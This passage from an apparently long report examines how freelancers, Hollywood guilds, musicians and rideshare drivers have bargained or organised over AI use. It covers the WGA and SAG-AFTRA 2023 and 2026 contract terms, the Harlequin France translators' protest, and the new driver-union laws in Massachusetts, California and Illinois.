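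Clients can also use contracts to gain rights over AI. The Freelancers Union has heard from members whose clients pressed them to sign away their likeness for digital replicas, or put such a clause in the contract without mentioning it. On marketplaces, a client and a freelancer often set the terms privately. Hwang et al. (2026) studied freelance platforms partly because individual workers and clients there can define their own AI use and expectations, whereas companies often make AI policies out of sight.

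Because contracts are private, outsiders can't easily tell how many clients have accepted a model clause, or whether those that did would otherwise have used AI. A publisher that had no plans for machine translation loses nothing by promising not to use it. A clause would be better evidence of influence if it led a publisher to drop an existing plan to use AI.

### Labels for human work

The Authors Guild launched its Human Authored label in January 2025. An author registers a book, signs an agreement that AI generated no more than a trivial amount of its text, and receives a logo and a registration number that readers can check in a public database. Authors may use AI to check spelling but not to rewrite full sentences. Registration is free for members and $10 a title for others.

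The Authors Guild doesn't check books for AI-generated text because it knows of no truly reliable test, according to its *Human Authored FAQ*. Instead, it verifies authors' identities and limits how many new titles each can register in a year. The logo is a trademark, so if an author lies, the Guild can sue for breach of licence and trademark infringement. Whether this deters cheating depends on how often people notice it.

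In the first year, more than 1,250 authors registered nearly 4,000 titles. The label was then open only to Guild members, about 7% of whom used it. In March 2026, when the Guild opened the label to all authors with books published in the US, Publishers Weekly (2026) reported a total of more than 3,000 authors and 5,000 titles. These figures are probably rough, because 1,750 additional authors would normally bring more than 1,000 additional titles. The Society of Authors runs the label for books published in the UK.

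A translation needs its own certificate, so a literary translator can show that a person translated the book as well as wrote it. Copywriters can't use the label because it covers only books. Designers get a small benefit because the Guild doesn't allow the logo on AI-generated covers. That restriction also applies to publishers, which can buy certificates in bulk.

The label is a form of notice, but the author gives it to readers. It doesn't tell translators what a publisher plans to do or give anyone a say in the plan, so it falls short of even a hearing. It might still increase freelancers' leverage if readers care. The Publisher's *Readers can't spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (2026) reports that readers prefer human literary translations two times out of three, though they can't reliably tell which are which. A reader who buys one novel has no second translation to compare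 it with, so without labels a publisher may lose very few sales by using AI.

### Protest against Harlequin France

In late 2025, several dozen freelance translators for the French division of Harlequin, a romance publisher owned by HarperCollins, learned by phone that their current contracts would be their last. According to ATLF (2025), which protested jointly with the translators' collective En chair et en os ("in flesh and bone"), an agency named Fluent Planet would run the novels through translation software and hire freelancers to correct the results. The translators could apply for that work at lower pay, with no guarantee of getting it, and many refused.

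Some of the translators had worked for Harlequin for up to twenty years. But they were legally independent authors, so the publisher did not have to dismiss them or give them notice, and they had no right to unemployment benefit. The associations called it "un plan social invisible", an invisible redundancy plan. French companies generally have to consult employees' representatives before making large-scale redundancies, but Harlequin did not have to consult the translators.

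HarperCollins France told Publishers Weekly (2026) that it was "conducting tests" with Fluent Planet, and that the agency used experienced translators who relied on AI for part of their work. It said that no Harlequin collection had been translated solely by machine, and that it wanted to keep publishing many titles at a low price, such as €4.99 for one series, despite falling sales. These statements do not contradict the translators' main complaint. A publisher can test a process while ending its translators' contracts, and a novel translated by machine and then corrected by a person has not been translated solely by machine.

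The protest drew international coverage, including from 404 Media, and led the publisher to explain itself publicly. There is no sign that it changed the publisher's plan or got any translator's contract renewed. It ranks below a hearing on the scale of voice because the publisher did not ask the translators what they thought before acting and spoke to the press only afterward. The phone calls were not useful notice either, since the only decision they left the translators was whether to correct machine drafts for less money.

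The protest may have influenced other publishers, who saw how such a switch affects a publisher's reputation, but that is hard to observe. A €4.99 romance novel is also a difficult test, because its readers are probably more sensitive to price than readers of literary fiction. Publicity might work better if it did not depend on one burst of news. Germany's orchestra musicians' union publishes a map that colours each orchestra by the fees it pays, and translators could keep a similar public list of publishers that use machine drafts.

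### Do services get in the way of bargaining?

Critics of organizations like the Freelancers Union argue that they replace bargaining with customer service. Members get insurance, templates and legal tips, which help each of them cope with clients but do not reduce the clients' power. Offe and Wiesenthal had a similar objection to members-only benefits. Politicians may also accept such an organization as the voice of freelancers, even though it has nothing it could withhold to win concessions.

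An organization needs members before it can bargain, and services attract them, as Olson's argument about member benefits predicts. Freelancers seem to want services. In a European survey of media, arts and entertainment workers that Pehar summarizes, workers asked for information, training, legal advice and contract templates, while their unions emphasized collective agreements and common standards. The Authors Guild recruited a record 756 members in September 2025, when the AI company Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books and many authors needed help with claims. The Guild also uses its resources to campaign for collective bargaining rights.

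The Freelancers Union's history supports this reply less. Its services attracted a very large membership over more than 25 years, but they did not lead to bargaining, and the union lost most of its revenue when its insurance business ended. Antitrust law could explain the absence of bargaining as well as a lack of ambition could. Places where freelancers can legally bargain are a fairer test, and there the Croatian and Finnish unions have offered them both services and bargaining.

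Freelancers who are out of work have no work to withhold, even if they belong to a union or use its services. Bectu, a British union for film, television and theatre workers, found that 39% of the creative freelancers it surveyed were out of work and only 48% were always paid on time, according to Prospect's *No work, no savings, no pension, no support* (2025). The report's recommendations for freelancers, such as sick pay and action on late payment, went mainly to the government. The Harlequin translators also had little work left to withhold. EU guidelines would probably have protected them if they had jointly demanded talks with a publisher of that size, but their last contracts were already running out when they protested.

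## How Hollywood's guilds bargain over AI for project workers

Like the Harlequin translators, screenwriters have no permanent job. A studio hires them for one film or one season. But the big American studios can't offer them Harlequin's terms, because a studio that gives a screenwriter an AI draft must pay the writer as if there had been no draft.

The union behind that rule dates from the 1930s, when Hollywood's actors and writers unionized as executives at studios close to collapse forced pay cuts on them (Pearce, 2026, *The fight that Hollywood and newsrooms have in common*).

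### An employer for every job

When a studio commissions a script, the writer becomes its employee until the work is finished, even if that takes only a few weeks. Screenwriters therefore have bargaining rights that freelancers lack, and their union can agree on minimum fees with the studios. By contrast, the Dramatists Guild lost its antitrust protection for similar terms because playwrights sold a finished product.

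The Writers Guild of America (WGA) consists of two unions, East and West, that negotiate jointly with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which signs on behalf of a list of companies. Their contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement, sets the least a company may pay for each type of writing. The version signed in April, for example, sets a minimum of $57,500 for replacing nearly all of an existing screenplay for a high-budget film (WGA, 2026). Writers with a bigger reputation can still ask for more, so members only have to agree on the lowest acceptable fee. This avoids some of the disagreement that Offe and Wiesenthal saw inside unions.

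The guild's working rules forbid members to write for companies that have not signed its agreement. This gives producers who want experienced screenwriters a strong reason to sign, and leaves producers who have signed with less reason to fear cheaper rivals.

The agreement also covers many writers who would otherwise be selling a product. A studio that buys a finished screenplay for a modest price must employ the writer to rewrite it. It then owes health contributions on both the purchase price and the rewrite fee.

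The guild settles disputes over who wrote a script. Any writer who worked on it can ask for arbitration, and the studio must then hand over the drafts and source material. A guild committee normally decides within 21 business days, and the studio has to accept the result. Credit determines who receives residuals (payments for reuse), which come to about $89,000 over three years for a one-hour episode made for one of the largest streaming services.

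Health insurance also gives writers a reason to work under the guild agreement. They qualify by earning enough under it in a year, $46,759 at the time of the 2026 talks and $53,773 from July 2027, and can earn points that extend their coverage between jobs. Work for a company outside the agreement earns no credit toward the insurance. This makes the insurance one of Olson's selective incentives, though it depends more on covered work than on guild membership.

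The insurance makes writers more expensive to hire, which is a drawback when they compete with AI. Studios now pay 16.25% of a writer's earnings into the health fund, up to a cap, so a studio pays another $16,250 for a writer who earns $100,000. Studios pay no contributions for using a language model, and the fund shrinks when they hire fewer people.

### The strike of 2023

The writers went on strike on 2 May 2023 over issues including pay, staffing, income from streaming and AI. According to *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), an article on a Harvard Law School site, writers expected that studios would generate a first draft with AI and then hire a person to revise it, because revision pays much less than original writing. Mike Schur, who created *The Good Place* and sat on the guild's bargaining committee, thought studios might decide before the next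 negotiations in 2026 that they no longer needed writers.

According to the Authors Guild, the studios were unwilling to negotiate over AI when the writers' strike began and offered annual meetings about new technology instead. On 14 July the actors walked out too, and for more than ten weeks the studios had neither writers nor actors. Negotiators for the writers and studios reached a tentative agreement on 24 September. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) reported that writers could return to work on 27 September, after 148 days on strike.

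The AI terms are in Article 72 of the agreement that the WGA (2023) signed. Under these terms, AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer", which means the text it produces doesn't count as "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns writers pay and credit. The WGA summarized this to members as a rule that AI can't write or rewrite literary material, but the clause is a definition and doesn't by itself stop a studio from filming a script that no person wrote.

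The rules on pay have more practical effect. They apply when a company gives a writer unpublished AI text and tells the writer to base a script on it. The company must disclose that AI produced the text. It can't pay the writer less by treating the text as an earlier draft, or reduce the writer's credit by treating it as source material. It also can't use the text to deny the writer "separated rights", which the writer of original material keeps or gets paid for, such as the rights to sequels.

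In the agreement's worked example, a company gives Writer A an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite. It must pay A at least the minimum for a complete screenplay, plus the extra payment due to writers who start without assigned material. If the company then hires Writer B to rewrite A's version, B gets the ordinary rewrite minimum. Under this rule, the client of the 1,000 translators would still owe the full 100 to the first translator on each job, so a machine draft would not reduce that translator's fee.

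These protections cover only AI text that nobody has published or used before. A studio could try to get around them by publishing an AI-written story online and then "adapting" it like a novel, so the companies promised not to publish AI text for that purpose.

Companies cannot require writers to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script, but they can require other AI tools, such as software that checks for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent and must follow its policies. Each side can therefore keep AI out of the writer's own work, and a writer who likes working with AI has less freedom under the agreement than a freelance novelist.

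The two sides left open whether writers' scripts may be used to train AI. The guild reserved the right to argue that this use breaks the law or infringes rights the writers have kept. The companies also agreed to meet the guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss their current and planned uses of AI.

The pay rules don't help writers who aren't hired. Another part of the 2023 agreement partly fills that gap, though it doesn't mention AI, by requiring a minimum number of writers for each television season. A season of seven to twelve episodes needs at least five writers, unless one person writes all of it. A studio that used AI to speed up the writing would still have to hire that many. Films have no such minimum, and a studio can still make fewer series.

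### What the 2026 agreement added

The next agreement runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. The guild kept all the AI terms from 2023 and won a new one on training. If a company licenses scripts covered by the agreement for training a generative AI system, it must notify the guild in writing. The guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any".

The clause requires notice only when a studio licenses scripts to an outside company, receives payment for the licence, and the AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio could therefore train a private model on its own scripts, or pass them to AI researchers at a parent technology company, without telling the guild. The clause also sets no deadline for notice and refers to a company that "grants" a licence, so the guild may hear about a deal only after the studio has signed it.

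The guild's AI rights differ widely in strength when ranked by the four degrees of voice:

| Term | Agreement | Degree of voice |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings at least twice a year on studios' current and planned use of AI | 2023 | Hearing |
| Right to request a meeting about a training licence, including any pay | 2026 | Hearing, if the meeting comes before the decision |
| Disclosure to a writer that assigned text came from AI | 2023 | Notice |
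| Written notice to the guild of certain training licences | 2026 | Notice |
| Writer's right to refuse to write with AI | 2023 | Consent, for that writer's work |
| Full pay and credit for work based on an AI draft | 2023 | None (compensation) |

The guild obtained all of these through bargaining, the third degree. Its strongest opportunity to bargain comes when the agreement expires, next in 2030. The usual term is three years, and the AMPTP had wanted five, according to Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract*. The four-year term is long for a field that has changed as fast as AI, though the guild can keep asking for its twice-yearly meetings.

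Health insurance dominated the 2026 talks. The WGA told members that the cost of its main medical plan had risen 13% a year since 2019, while a shrinking industry had left fewer writers in work. It calculated that a writer had to earn nearly $190,000 a year, about four times the minimum to qualify for coverage, before the resulting contributions covered the average cost of care. The guild won a projected $280 million in new health funding from the companies. In return, members will pay higher premiums and need higher earnings to qualify.

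Members approved the agreement by 4,282 votes to 456, or 90.38%, according to *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026), published by the guild's eastern branch, WGAE. Only 4,738 of more than 11,000 members voted, compared with about 9,000 in 2023. Turnout is a poor measure of members' willingness to strike, since people tend to vote less when the result seems certain. But the studios know that a union whose members are worried about losing their health insurance probably has less bargaining power to use on AI.

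### Actors and synthetic performers

Actors also work from project to project. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, was on strike for 118 days in 2023 and won its first AI protections. Many members objected to the deal. Producers could still use a "synthetic performer", an AI-generated character that resembles no particular actor, as long as they notified the union and gave it a chance to bargain. The contract also didn't ban training AI on members' performances, and it let producers make a digital scan a condition of employment, as DLA Piper (2023) pointed out.

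May and Paris, of Rutgers University, analysed that contract along with news coverage and the union's statements. They found that technology companies and the media had presented AI's effects as inevitable, and that this "common sense" shaped the negotiations, according to Rutgers' *How Labor Movements May Help Rebalance Power in the Technology Sector*. A study of language can't show which terms the union would otherwise have won. The same attitude appears in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*, an article on the 2026 deal, which treats an outright ban as impossible for any union to negotiate.

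May and Paris also found that AI's status in US labor law is unclear. Employers must bargain over "mandatory" subjects such as pay and hours, but they may refuse to discuss "permissive" ones. May and Paris wanted the law to treat AI more broadly as a permissive subject. Permissive status would allow negotiations over AI without requiring them, so a union with little power would gain more if AI counted as mandatory.

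SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement runs from July 2026 to June 2030, and 91.4% of those who voted approved it, Screen Daily reported. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) gives the main terms. Producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and say they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. The synthetic is compared not only with live actors but also with their digital replicas, for which actors have rights to consent and payment. A producer who wants a synthetic to do a dangerous stunt therefore has to show why an actor's replica couldn't do it.

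The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's sources. The union had been expected to ask for a fee equal to what an actor would have earned, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated character Tilly Norwood, but the studios rejected the idea. Instead, a producer must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than the actor's lost pay.

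The possibility of higher damages matters because a producer may find it cheaper to pay limited damages than to hire an actor. Suppose an actor would cost $50,000 and a synthetic performer $5,000, and the producer expects a 50% chance of losing the arbitration. If damages could not exceed the actor's pay, the expected penalty would be $25,000, and using the synthetic performer would still save $20,000 on average. If the arbitrator could award $150,000, the expected penalty would be $75,000, and hiring the actor would be cheaper.

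Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that uncertainty itself deters the studios. He expected bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, a serious delay for a production with a studio booked. But an undefined standard could instead favor the studios if the first arbitrators accept weak reasons. Chuck Slavin, a background actor quoted in the Miami Herald, thought the agreement normalized synthetic performers when it should have drawn a firm line against them.

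The union therefore has the third degree of voice over synthetics on each production, without having to wait for the contract to expire, but it has no veto. Individual actors have something closer to consent over many uses of their own replicas. From July 2027, for example, producers will need an actor's permission before using a replica to dub a performance into another language.

The agreement also bars studios from using a replica during a strike if the use requires the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without that rule, a studio might finish a film with replicas of striking actors. The writers' AI article has no similar rule, so it doesn't stop a studio from trying to rely on AI scripts during the next writers' strike.

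### Musicians and the record labels

Musicians who play on other people's recordings offer another test of the same approach. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), a union for the US and Canada, negotiates a collective agreement with the major record labels, which own the recordings and have begun to license them to companies that generate music with AI.

The union sued over licences to two of those companies, Suno and Udio. It claims that Universal and Warner broke the collective agreement by licensing the recordings without paying the musicians, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. On 20 October 2026 it launched the Human Made, Human Paid campaign, ahead of talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records that were due to resume on 3 November. It wants musicians to have the power to approve or refuse the use of their performances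 to train AI, and to receive credit and payment, the Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026) reports.

There is no sign of an agreement yet. The right to refuse would be much stronger than the notice that writers and actors obtained. It would also reduce the value of what the labels are selling, since an AI company wants a whole catalogue and a single recording can involve dozens of players. *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026), published on the artists' rights blog The Trichordist, describes the dispute as one over whether copyright owners can bargain away interests that belong to the performers. Freelance translators and illustrators who have signed away their rights are in a similar position, but they have no collective agreement to sue under.

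### What a translator or copywriter could copy

Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the writers' deal would become a model for other content industries. By 2026 Hollywood's directors also had AI terms in their agreement, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. But the directors, like the writers, are unionized and bargain with the same studios, so the model is harder to transfer to freelancers who have neither advantage.

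Hollywood's small number of major buyers may be the hardest thing to reproduce. One association can sign for most of the large studios, and four companies cover the major record labels. A translator's three publishers could conceivably bargain through a trade association if they wanted to or a law required it. The copywriter's six clients, perhaps a dentist, a charity, a hotel and a few shops, have no reason to form one.

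Employee status would be easier to copy, at least on paper. A publisher could employ a translator for the six months it takes to translate a novel, just as a studio employs a screenwriter for one script. The Authors Guild objects that employers own the copyright in their employees' work. Screenwriters accept this, and their union has bargained back part of what they lose, including residuals, credits and separated rights. A translator without a union would give up the copyright and get little in return. Publishers would also have to pay payroll taxes, and some would probably hire fewer translators.

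Hollywood's treatment of finished scripts suggests a compromise in which a publisher buys the translation and also employs the translator to revise it. A court might still see a token revision job as a way around antitrust law. The arrangement would be more convincing for post-editing, which is already mostly labor.

Freelancers' organizations could offer insurance or pensions to people who aren't employees, as the Freelancers Union once did. But in Hollywood, the companies pay for most of the insurance. To copy that, translators would need publishers to contribute a percentage of each fee, so they would still need somebody to bargain with.

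Timing also helped the screenwriters. A television series needs new scripts on schedule and often last-minute rewrites during filming, when actors and crew are already on the payroll, so a walkout gets more expensive by the day. A publisher waiting for a translation might postpone one book, but it usually has others to sell, and the copywriter's clients can replace a missing product page in an afternoon. Even with this advantage, the screenwriters needed five months, and a second strike by actors, to get the AI terms.

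Screenwriters also negotiated early. In 2023 the studios had little experience using AI to write scripts, and TheWrap notes that they have always been reluctant to make rules for technology before it has an established use. That reluctance helped cause the strikes, but it also meant the guild was defending jobs that still existed. Many copywriters who bargained now would be trying to recover work that their clients have already moved to AI.

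### When the employer is weak too

Pearce, a journalist, argues that even strong media unions are bargaining with the wrong companies. Film studios and newspapers are losing audiences and advertising to much larger technology platforms, which employ almost none of the people whose work they carry. Meta and OpenAI don't have to fear a strike by the cast of a television drama. Pearce sees media work splitting into a shrinking group of unionized staff at a few big firms and a growing number of unorganized freelancers, many of whom depend on the same platforms.

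The 2026 writers' talks fit this argument fairly well. The guild could win more health funding from the studios, but it couldn't make them order more series. If audiences move to YouTube, even a perfect AI clause in a studio contract will cover a smaller share of what people watch. The argument is less convincing where the employer is a technology company, such as Amazon or Apple, whose streaming services show guild-covered programmes. But the guild deals with their film and television businesses, not with the people who build their AI models.

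The studios hold the rights to scripts and films that AI developers want. In December 2024 the WGA wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Amazon MGM Studios, urging them to stop AI companies from using writers' work without permission. The guild's page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also lists its briefs in copyright cases and its lobbying for new laws. The guild therefore needs the studios as allies against AI developers while bargaining with them over pay. It has the new notice clause partly because the studios may prefer to sell the scripts rather than defend them.

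Freelancers have another problem, because their clients are often weaker than a film studio and may gain more from AI. Pearce notes that independent producers use it to replace the colleagues they no longer have. When the US Department of Justice opposed the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, it gave the example of a small publisher using AI to illustrate an article that might otherwise have needed a photographer or a licence. That publisher could well be a former journalist working alone, unable to afford a photographer's minimum fee and with no staff who could strike on the photographer's behalf.

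## What organizing has achieved for platform workers

Drivers for ride-hailing apps such as Uber and Lyft deal with much richer companies than that publisher. They are platform workers, people who get work through an app or website that matches workers with customers and often manages both. They resemble the copywriter in that they work alone, US law generally treats them as independent contractors, and the app offers any fare they turn down to somebody else. AI threatens their trade too, because Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Their record is therefore a good test of what scattered, self-employed people can win, though drivers have the advantage that nearly all of them work for the same two companies.

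### Proposition 22

California first tried to make drivers employees. In October 2020, a state appeals court ruled that Assembly Bill 5 barred Uber and Lyft from treating their drivers as contractors. The next month, voters reversed that result by approving Proposition 22, which ride-hailing companies had spent more than $200 million promoting (Leathley, 2026, *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official*).

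The measure makes drivers contractors if the company leaves them free to choose their hours, refuse any ride, drive for competing apps and do other work. The copywriter with six clients would pass a similar test. In return for contractor status, the companies must provide guaranteed minimum pay, accident insurance and, for drivers who qualify, a health care subsidy. The legislature can amend the measure only by a seven-eighths vote in each house, and only to further its purpose.

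A group of drivers and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) sued in 2021. The trial court struck down the whole measure, a divided Court of Appeal restored most of it in March 2023, and the state Supreme Court unanimously upheld drivers' contractor status in July 2024 (Liu, 2024, *Castellanos v. State of California*). The justices considered only whether that status conflicted with the legislature's constitutional power over workers' compensation, so they did not rule on collective bargaining.

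The Court of Appeal's decision mattered more for bargaining. According to California Workplace Law Blog's *California Supreme Court Upholds Proposition 22 as Constitutional* (2024), the court struck down Proposition 22's definition of an "amendment" because it violated the separation of powers. That definition had covered laws that let an organization represent drivers, so they would have needed the seven-eighths majority. After the ruling, California could give drivers bargaining rights by an ordinary vote, as long as they remained contractors.

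### How the Massachusetts law works

Massachusetts voters were the first to approve that combination, in November 2024. The ballot measure, published by the Massachusetts Legislature as *An Act Giving Transportation Network Drivers the Option to Form a Union*, sets out a sequence of steps.

Every quarter, the companies tell the state labor board who has completed at least five rides in the past six months. The board finds the median number of rides and classes everyone above it as an active driver. Only active drivers' signatures count, so people who drive only on occasional weekends can't dilute the result.

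A union that collects signatures from 5% of active drivers receives the names, phone numbers, and postal and email addresses of all active drivers, and the companies must notify drivers that the union wants to represent them. With signatures from 25%, the union can become the exclusive representative, the only one entitled to bargain for every driver in the state. If fewer than half have signed, the board waits seven days before granting that status. During that time, a rival union with 25% support, or proof that 25% of active drivers want no union, would force an election.

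The companies must then bargain in good faith over pay, benefits and working conditions, including the reasons for cutting off a driver's access to the app ("deactivation"). They can negotiate through an industry association. If they don't form one, an agreement needs the approval of at least two companies that together provide 80% of rides, so any company with more than a fifth of the market can block it.

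Drivers with at least 100 trips in the previous quarter vote on the agreement. If most of those voting approve, it goes to the state's Secretary of Labor, whose approval makes it binding on the whole industry for up to three years. The state's role is meant to secure state-action immunity from antitrust law, which Seattle's 2015 ordinance failed to obtain.

The union also has a way to break a deadlock. After 180 days without an agreement, either side can ask for a mediator, and 30 days later for an arbitrator, who sets the terms subject to the Secretary's approval. The companies therefore cannot impose their last offer, as employers generally can, which partly makes up for drivers' weak leverage. But arbitration is a considerable risk for the union, because drivers must first vote on whether to go to arbitration or remove the union altogether.

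If the state has 70,000 qualifying drivers, roughly the number the union claims to represent, about 35,000 would count as active. The union would then need 1,750 signatures to get the contact list and 8,750 to be certified, so one-eighth of the drivers could choose a representative for all of them.

The contact list seems to have helped a great deal. The Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations determined that the App Drivers Union, which SEIU and a machinists' union support, had reached 5% on 8 December 2025, about 13 months after the vote. The union reached 25% only five months later, according to the department's *Notice to active rideshare drivers regarding 25% designation of representative* (2026). Some of the earlier delay must have come from the state writing rules, so the comparison exaggerates the list's effect. Still, the list gave the union a way to contact everyone it hoped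 to recruit, which Dynamo's organizers never had.

### Three states compared

The Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Certification of Exclusive Bargaining Representative* (2026) made the App Drivers Union the representative of all the state's ride-hailing drivers on 22 May. It confirms support from "at least 25%" of active drivers but gives no exact share. Organizers put the unit at nearly 70,000 people, according to *Uber, Lyft drivers in Massachusetts certify first statewide ride-hailing union* (Willingham, 2026). Labor leaders called the certification the largest private-sector organizing win since Ford's car workers unionized in 1941. That comparison counts everyone the union represents, and most of them may never have signed anything.

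California's law, AB 1340, passed as part of a deal with ride-hailing companies. Unions had been fighting a separate bill to cut the liability insurance that the companies must provide, and lawmakers agreed with the companies to pass both bills in amended form, Leathley reports. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1340 on 3 October 2025, and the state labor board recognized the California Gig Workers Union, an SEIU affiliate, on 9 September 2026.

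Estimates of the Californian unit's size range from potentially 200,000 drivers, in Jacobin's *The Union Deal That's Undermining Gig Workers*, to Newsom's "up to 800,000", reported in Bloomberg Government's *California Gig Drivers Can Unionize After Newsom Signs Bill* (2025). The law defines the unit as all drivers in the state, active or not, according to Proskauer's *Fast Tracking Union Representation* (2025). Many people drive for only a few weeks, so the larger number may be a reasonable estimate of everyone covered, while far fewer drive regularly.

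Illinois passed the third law, which took effect as soon as the governor signed it in August 2026, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Villivalam law allows rideshare drivers to unionize*. The companies had 90 days to submit their first lists of drivers, so a union had little time to qualify before the end of the year.

| | Massachusetts | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Ballot measure, November 2024 | Statute, signed October 2025 | Statute, signed August 2026 |
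| Signatures needed for contact list | 5% of active drivers | 10% | 10% |
| Signatures needed for certification | 25% of active drivers | 30% | 30% |
| Union certified | May 2026 | September 2026 | No sign yet |
| Drivers covered (supporters' estimates) | About 70,000 | Up to 800,000 | More than 100,000 |
| First contract by early December 2026 | No sign yet | No sign yet | No sign yet |

In California, the union was still planning in late September to survey drivers about their priorities before bargaining. It won't collect dues until drivers ratify a contract, according to KPBS (2026). Massachusetts drivers don't have to pay dues even after ratification. These rules remove one reason not to sign up, but the unions still face the free-rider problem Olson described.

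Illinois has an unusual way of funding a drivers' union. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Transportation Network Driver Labor Relations Act*, the large companies pay the state 4 cents per trip, which rises to 20 cents once the board certifies a union. Sixteen of those cents go to the union as a grant, so a million trips would bring it $160,000. The union may spend this money on bargaining, educating drivers about their rights and enforcing those rights, but not on lobbying or political contributions.

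### The talks in Massachusetts

Bargaining began in August 2026. By 17 November, the union and the companies had tentatively agreed on how to handle grievances and arbitration but disagreed over the steps before a deactivation. They had not yet discussed pay (Solis, 2026, *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*). Hundreds of drivers rallied that day, and union leaders complained that the companies lacked urgency (Adame, 2026, *Massachusetts rideshare drivers rally for fair contract, higher wages*). Lyft said it was bargaining in good faith and wanted to be able to act quickly on serious safety concerns.

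The 180 days ran out the next day. According to the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rideshare Driver Unionization*, either side could then request a mediator. An arbitrator could not enter the dispute before mid-December, and the drivers' vote, hearings and state review would probably take the process well into 2027. Two years after voters passed the law, drivers have a recognized representative, and companies must respond to it, but the drivers have no new terms of work.

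The dispute over deactivation is partly about AI. Mike Vartabedian, the union's principal officer, told Solis that the apps had shut out some drivers whose facial recognition checks failed because they had shaved or taken the photo outside the car. If the union wins a right to notice and a human review before such a decision takes effect, self-employed people will have obtained a rule on AI deployment by bargaining. The rule would affect a system that can already end a driver's income overnight, though it would not limit driverless cars.

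Illinois drivers would have more trouble negotiating such rules. Their law requires companies to bargain over deactivation, pay and information about earnings, but it also gives each company "exclusive control" over its algorithm, software, pricing and operations, which no agreement may take away. A union could presumably demand an appeal after a wrongful deactivation. A demand that the company stop using facial recognition would probably fail, and a demand to limit driverless cars almost certainly would. The bargaining requirement may also conflict with the control clause over pay, because the algorithm calculates what each driver earns. The law therefore gives drivers the third degree of voice, bargaining, but excludes the decisions where AI matters most.

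None of the three laws has faced a full test in court. MacDonald and Ring, writing for a law firm that represents employers, expect challenges under antitrust, constitutional and federal labor law (*Massachusetts Rideshare Drivers Sign Up for Unionization*). States can pass such laws only because the National Labor Relations Act excludes independent contractors. If a court decided that drivers were employees under that act, a state could no longer run its own bargaining system for them, and the Illinois law includes a provision that would end it in that case. Unions that rely on these laws therefore have a reason not to argue that drivers are employees.

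### British Columbia took the other route

The Canadian province of British Columbia changed its law in 2023 to treat online platform workers as employees, according to Phenomenal World's *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing*. A local branch of the United Food and Commercial Workers then organized about 1,000 Uber drivers in Victoria. In spring 2026 the drivers won a contract, the first of its kind in North America.

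The contract includes signing and quarterly bonuses based on completed rides, a 5% yearly increase in some fees, $500 for health benefits and a formal procedure for disputes. These gains are modest, and the contract does not appear to cover automation. But the drivers did not have to bargain for a minimum wage or other basic rights, because they already had these as employees.

The comparison with Massachusetts isn't quite fair. The Victoria drivers dealt with one company in one city, and an agreement for 1,000 people would affect Uber's costs much less than one for 70,000. British Columbia's law also came a year earlier. British Columbia's experience shows that a legislature can make drivers employees without Uber leaving, but not how many drivers would choose that status. Translators would have more reason than drivers to refuse it, because they could lose their copyrights.

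### The bill on driverless cars

In 2026 Massachusetts lawmakers considered an industry-backed bill that would have regulated driverless vehicles and opened the way for services such as Waymo's to expand in the state. The bill had not passed when the legislative session ended. Autumn Weintraub, executive director of the App Drivers Union, told Phenomenal World, "If we weren't organized here, this would have gone through this year."

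This is the closest drivers have come to influencing AI governance, and no bargaining agreement in this field has achieved as much. As of May, Massachusetts still required a licensed human operator in driverless cars that companies tested on public roads, according to Willingham. While a rule like that remains in force, a company can't replace its drivers with software, whatever its contract with them allows.

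The evidence that the union helped defeat the bill is much weaker than the evidence that legislators dropped it. The union's role is described by its director, who has a strong incentive to claim credit while drivers are deciding whether to support the union. Independent support could come from legislators explaining why they dropped the bill, or from a record of votes that changed after drivers visited the State House, but neither seems to be publicly available.

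The timing fits the claim reasonably well. The union had contact details for about half the state's drivers from December 2025, and it held a rally outside the State House four days after its certification in May. Legislators had reason to listen to it because it spoke for people in nearly every district.

The bill's failure has other plausible explanations. Most bills fail in any legislature, some because they run out of time. The Teamsters, a much older and larger union, have campaigned in several states to keep human operators in vehicles. Safety concerns alone could have stopped the bill, especially in a state that had not yet allowed tests without a person in the car. The smaller union may have been one of several causes, and the bill might have failed without it. Supporters can reintroduce the bill in the next session.

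Even if the union deserves the credit, translators and copywriters would find it hard to repeat this success. Drivers were defending an existing restriction, so they won when the legislature did nothing. No law requires a person to translate a novel or write a product page, so clients can use AI for this work unless lawmakers restrict it. Freelancers would have to get a bill passed, which takes far more support than blocking one.

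The drivers' bargaining rights also played no formal part. The Massachusetts law requires companies that use drivers to negotiate with the drivers' union, but it would probably not cover an entirely driverless service, which has no drivers for the union to represent. The law did help to create an organization with a contact list, staff and public standing, which could then lobby. If the union's account is right, legislators gave drivers at least a hearing, and the drivers' leverage came from political support.

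### New rights in Europe and an international convention

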